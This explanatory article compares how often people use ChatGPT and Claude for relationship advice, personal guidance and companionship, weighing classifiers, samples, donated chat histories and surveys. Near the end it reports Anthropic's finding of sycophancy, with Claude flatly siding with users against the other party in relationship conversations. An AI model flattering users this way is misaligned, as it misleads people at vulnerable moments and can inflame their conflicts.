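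The sample also leaves out some of the people most relevant to the debate about dependence. Everyone in it had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person who relied on a chatbot for company might well have refused.

The amount of time people usually spent on AI each day made no difference to the effect (p = 0.97). In the earlier trial, heavier users fared worse, so this contrast is another reason not to assume that time spent caused the harm there. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break. Perhaps AI had become a bigger part of their routines, but early adopters may also differ from newer users in other ways.

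A low share of emotional conversations does not show that chatbots have little effect on social life. Anthropic's classifier would put a request for a recipe in the 97% of conversations that are not affective, yet asking a parent for the same recipe might have led to a long phone call. If Zhao and colleagues are right, a chatbot that nobody confided in could still leave its users slightly lonelier.

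The experiment doesn't show that practical use alone was responsible, because it blocked every kind of use at once. About four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at least occasionally, and a few important conversations could have mattered more than hundreds of routine ones. To separate the effects of the two kinds of use, an experiment would have to block only personal conversations for some people and only practical ones for others.

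## Personal guidance, relationship talk and companion roles: why other counts differ

Later counts of personal use range from about 2% of messages to about 15% of conversations. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers set their classifiers to detect. The hardest gap to explain is in relationship advice, which seems to be about ten times as common on ChatGPT as on Claude.

### Relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT

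The best-known low figure comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as relationships and personal reflection and a separate 0.4% as games and role play. Their random sample covered messages that adults on consumer plans sent between May 2024 and mid-2025, about 1.58 million according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A model labelled each message, with the ten preceding messages available as context. The percentages are therefore shares of messages, although De Vynck calls them shares of conversations in *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

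OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also sorts messages by what the user wanted, which gives a much larger number. It classes 11% of messages as "expressing", because the user wanted neither information nor a finished task. This figure shouldn't be quoted as the emotional share of ChatGPT use. The category probably includes messages like "haha, good one", even when the user isn't confiding in anyone, and probably excludes requests for advice about a failing marriage, which would count as "asking".

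Some advice about daily life also falls outside the 1.9%. Practical guidance, the largest topic at 28.3% of messages, includes how-to advice and questions about health and fitness. A question about how to sleep better during a divorce could be counted there instead.

OpenAI has continued the series under the name Signals. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the October 2026 release covers a million messages a month up to September 2026 and uses the same prompts as the original study. Practical guidance was at 28.1% in September. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) presents the results in charts, and its text gives no newer figure for relationships and personal reflection.

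With a million random messages, sampling error would move a 1.9% share by only about 0.03 percentage points either way. Classifier errors matter far more. Comparing releases is also risky, even for large topics. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that information seeking rose less in this release than in earlier data.

### Personal guidance on Claude

Anthropic counted 37,657 Claude conversations from March and April 2026 as personal guidance, or 5.9% of the sample. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

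This figure and the 2.9% from April 2025 cover different kinds of conversations, so comparing them doesn't show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year. Health, careers and money account for 64% of the guidance conversations, and many of those would not have counted as affective. The 2025 count also included roleplay and people who only wanted someone to listen, neither of which involves asking what to do.

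Anthropic also used a different model as the classifier and, in 2026, filtered the sample for unique users. If someone who confides in Claude every night counts once instead of several times, the share falls even if nobody's behaviour has changed. To measure growth, Anthropic would have to run the same prompt on samples drawn the same way in both years. The existing figures can't show whether affective use doubled, stayed level or fell.

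### Life advice on ChatGPT

Kashmir Hill reported the 15% from OpenAI's internal document in "A.I. Is His Wingman" (The New York Times, 29 November 2026). *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (Faisal and Sky TG24, 2026) reports that nearly half of the conversations seeking life advice concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. Outsiders can't inspect the prompt, sample or dates behind either number without the document.

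The missing definition matters when counting requests like those from Kyle, the man in Hill's article. He asks chatbots to polish his dating profile, interpret messages from his dates and draft appeals against a ban from the dating app Hinge. Under the published ChatGPT topic list, the profile and the appeals would probably count as writing, but a classifier for "life advice" might count all three.

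The ChatGPT figure is nearly half of 15%, or about 7% of conversations. The Claude figure for relationships is 12% of 5.9%, or about 0.7%. Both are shares of conversations, so the difference must come from something other than the unit counted.

Programming explains only a small part of the gap. The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for 'practical guidance'* cites an Anthropic finding that 36% of messages to Claude relate to code. Excluding that share of Claude's conversations would raise 0.7% to only 1.1%. About nine in ten Claude conversations would have to be about code for programming to explain the whole gap.

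Anthropic's categories are also narrower. It filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a quarrel with a manager could go under careers and one with a teenage son under parenting. Both could easily fit under "other interpersonal problems." But regrouping the topics can't close the gap either, because all personal guidance on Claude is about 6%, less than interpersonal advice alone on ChatGPT.

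Two main explanations remain, and both are probably true to some extent. OpenAI may have used a much looser test for advice, one that would count "what does this text mean?" as well as "what should I do?", and ChatGPT's users may bring it more of these problems. If OpenAI didn't filter for unique users as Anthropic did, that may widen the gap further, because OpenAI would count someone who asks about the same boyfriend every day many times.

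The 7% is also hard to reconcile with the 1.9% from ChatGPT itself. Assuming relationship conversations are of average length, both figures can be right only if about a quarter of the messages in them carry the relationships label. That could happen, because a request to reword a text to an ex counts as writing. Some people also keep everything in one long chat, and a classifier looking for any request for life advice could flag the whole chat because of a single question. Or people may ask for more advice now than they did in mid-2025.

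### Companion roles in 300 donated histories

Researchers outside the companies can get around some of this secrecy by asking users for their chats. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The participants requested their ChatGPT histories under the European Union's data-protection law and donated them. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label nearly 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025.

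Mental health, which included emotional support, relationship advice and ways of coping with anxiety or depression, was the topic of 5.7% of conversations. GPT-4o also classified ChatGPT's role in each turn, meaning one message and its reply. ChatGPT was an advisor in 47.6% of turns, an assistant in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%.

The 14.2% of turns classed as companionship include more than people seeking friendship. Karnam and colleagues define the companion role as social or empathetic interaction on a fairly equal footing. Roleplay made up 43.3% of companion use, and mental health 24.3%. The three roles cover nearly every turn, so a joke or a greeting, which involves neither advice nor a task, would probably count as companionship too.

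Very active users can also push the figure up. When the researchers calculated each participant's own percentage and averaged the results, the companion share was only 5.7% in May 2024 and 9.1% by mid-2025. (The first number matches the share for mental health by coincidence.)

For example, suppose nine people have 100 turns each, and ChatGPT acts as a companion in 5% of them. A tenth person has 900 turns, and it acts as a companion in 25% of them. The average of the ten people's percentages is 7%, but companion turns make up 15% of all turns because the tenth person supplied half of the total. The donated histories were uneven enough for this to matter. Participants averaged 461 conversations each, with a standard deviation of 531.

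The rise from 5.7% to 9.1% may reflect a real change in how people use ChatGPT, but the chatbot also changed. The share of its messages containing human-like language, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% to about 60% after mid-2024. Signs that users were treating it as a person stayed between 20% and 30%. GPT-4o assigned roles based on both sides of each conversation, so warmer replies may have made some turns look more companionable even where the user's behaviour had not changed.

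The companion share was 35.2% in voice conversations and 13.7% in the rest. The overall share was 14.2%, so voice must have supplied only about 2% of all turns, and a few talkative people could account for much of the difference. Karnam and colleagues suggest that speaking makes it easier to treat ChatGPT as a social partner. People who want company may also be more likely to choose voice, which would fit better with the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

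The sample is far from typical. All 300 participants had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which rules out casual users. 61% were men, and only four participants were 65 or older. Participants also had to share their chats for $5, and people with the most intimate conversations may well have refused.

GPT-4o's labels for ChatGPT's role also matched the human labels only 72% of the time, so wrong labels were about twice as common as companion turns. Many of the mistakes may have been between advisor and assistant, which wouldn't affect the companion share. But the check covered just 262 turns, and at the 14.2% rate only about 37 of them would be companion turns, too few to correct the estimate. Karnam and colleagues present their results as signs of a trend, not as precise measurements, and the trend is more useful.

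### Is therapy the top use of AI?

In 2025, Harvard Business Review published a ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders that listed "therapy and companionship" as the top use of generative AI. David Deming, a co-author of the ChatGPT study, replied that this was not true of ChatGPT, where the corresponding topic made up 1.9% of messages. Editing or critiquing users' own text made up 10.6%, and tutoring 10.2%.

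Zao-Sanders based the ranking on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People post about uses that strike them, and few would bother to post about translating an email. Belshaw, in *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, also objects that Reddit's users skew young and male and that the ranking was published without a methodology.

Which use ranks first also depends on how finely the other uses are divided. If writing is split into emails, speeches, cover letters and thirty other entries, a use with a 2% share could come first. Message data are much better evidence than forum posts of how often people do something. But Deming's figure covers adults on ChatGPT's consumer plans, not generative AI as a whole, and forum posts may be a fair guide to which uses people care about most.

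None of the company counts covers apps built for companionship, such as Character.AI. If someone spends three hours a night with an AI boyfriend on Character.AI and then asks ChatGPT for a recipe, OpenAI's statistics include only the recipe conversation.

### What surveys add

Surveys count people and can cover every chatbot a person uses, including companion apps. In a 2026 survey by The Washington Post and Elon University, 27% of respondents said they used AI chatbots for personal, emotional or social questions. According to the Korean news report *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* (김, 2026), the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,000 American adults and then drew a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users.

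The report doesn't make clear which group the 27% covers, although it refers to about one adult in three. If only regular users answered the question, and half of all adults use AI regularly, the figure for all adults would be about 14%. The question's wording is also broad enough that a person who once asked what to bring to a dinner party could reasonably say yes.

Surveys of young people often find much higher figures. 김 describes another survey, of 1,110 young South Korean jobseekers, in which 70% had confided in generative AI at some point. In the United States, The Hustle cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used AI for companionship, while Gizmodo cites a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that about one in three teenagers use chatbots for social interaction and relationships. Anthropic's counts and the published ChatGPT study cover only adults, so they exclude these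 teenagers.

| Share | What it measures | Out of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Games and role play on ChatGPT | Messages | May 2024 to mid-2025 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| 1.9% | Relationships and personal reflection on ChatGPT | Messages | May 2024 to mid-2025 | Chatterji and colleagues |
| 2.9% | Affective conversations on Claude | Conversations | April 2025 | Anthropic |
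| 5.7% | Mental health on ChatGPT | Conversations of 300 people | January 2023 to October 2025 | Karnam and colleagues |
| About 6% | Personal guidance on Claude | Conversations, filtered for unique users | March and April 2026 | Anthropic |
| 14.2% | ChatGPT as a companion | Turns of 300 people | January 2023 to October 2025 | Karnam and colleagues |
| About 15% | Life advice on ChatGPT | Conversations | Unpublished | OpenAI document, via Faisal |
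| 27% | Personal, emotional or social questions to any chatbot | Survey respondents | May 2026 | 김 |

### Small shares of a very large total

By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If the 1.9% holds for all of them, about 340 million messages a week concerned relationships or personal reflection, although that is a "fairly small" share, as OpenAI's researchers put it.

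The number of people who sent those messages is unknown. It was 34 million if each person sent ten a week, or 3.4 million if each sent a hundred. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at more than a billion, so the total has probably grown since.

A rare use can also account for a large part of a particular problem. Anthropic checked its guidance conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, and found it in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships were the subject of 12% of guidance conversations, so they made up about a third of the sycophantic ones. A common form of this was Claude agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong. Guyot (2026) reports in *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that overly categorical advice from their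 chatbots can inflame a conflict.

These sycophantic relationship conversations make up less than 0.2% of all the Claude conversations in the sample, but even one could do harm if it led someone to leave a partner. Anthropic also found people who said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and a single good answer could matter a great deal to them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the proportion of people using ChatGPT for "parasocial relationships" was "very small", De Vynck reports. That month, OpenAI reversed its decision to shut down GPT-4o after some users protested, saying they had formed valuable relationships with it.
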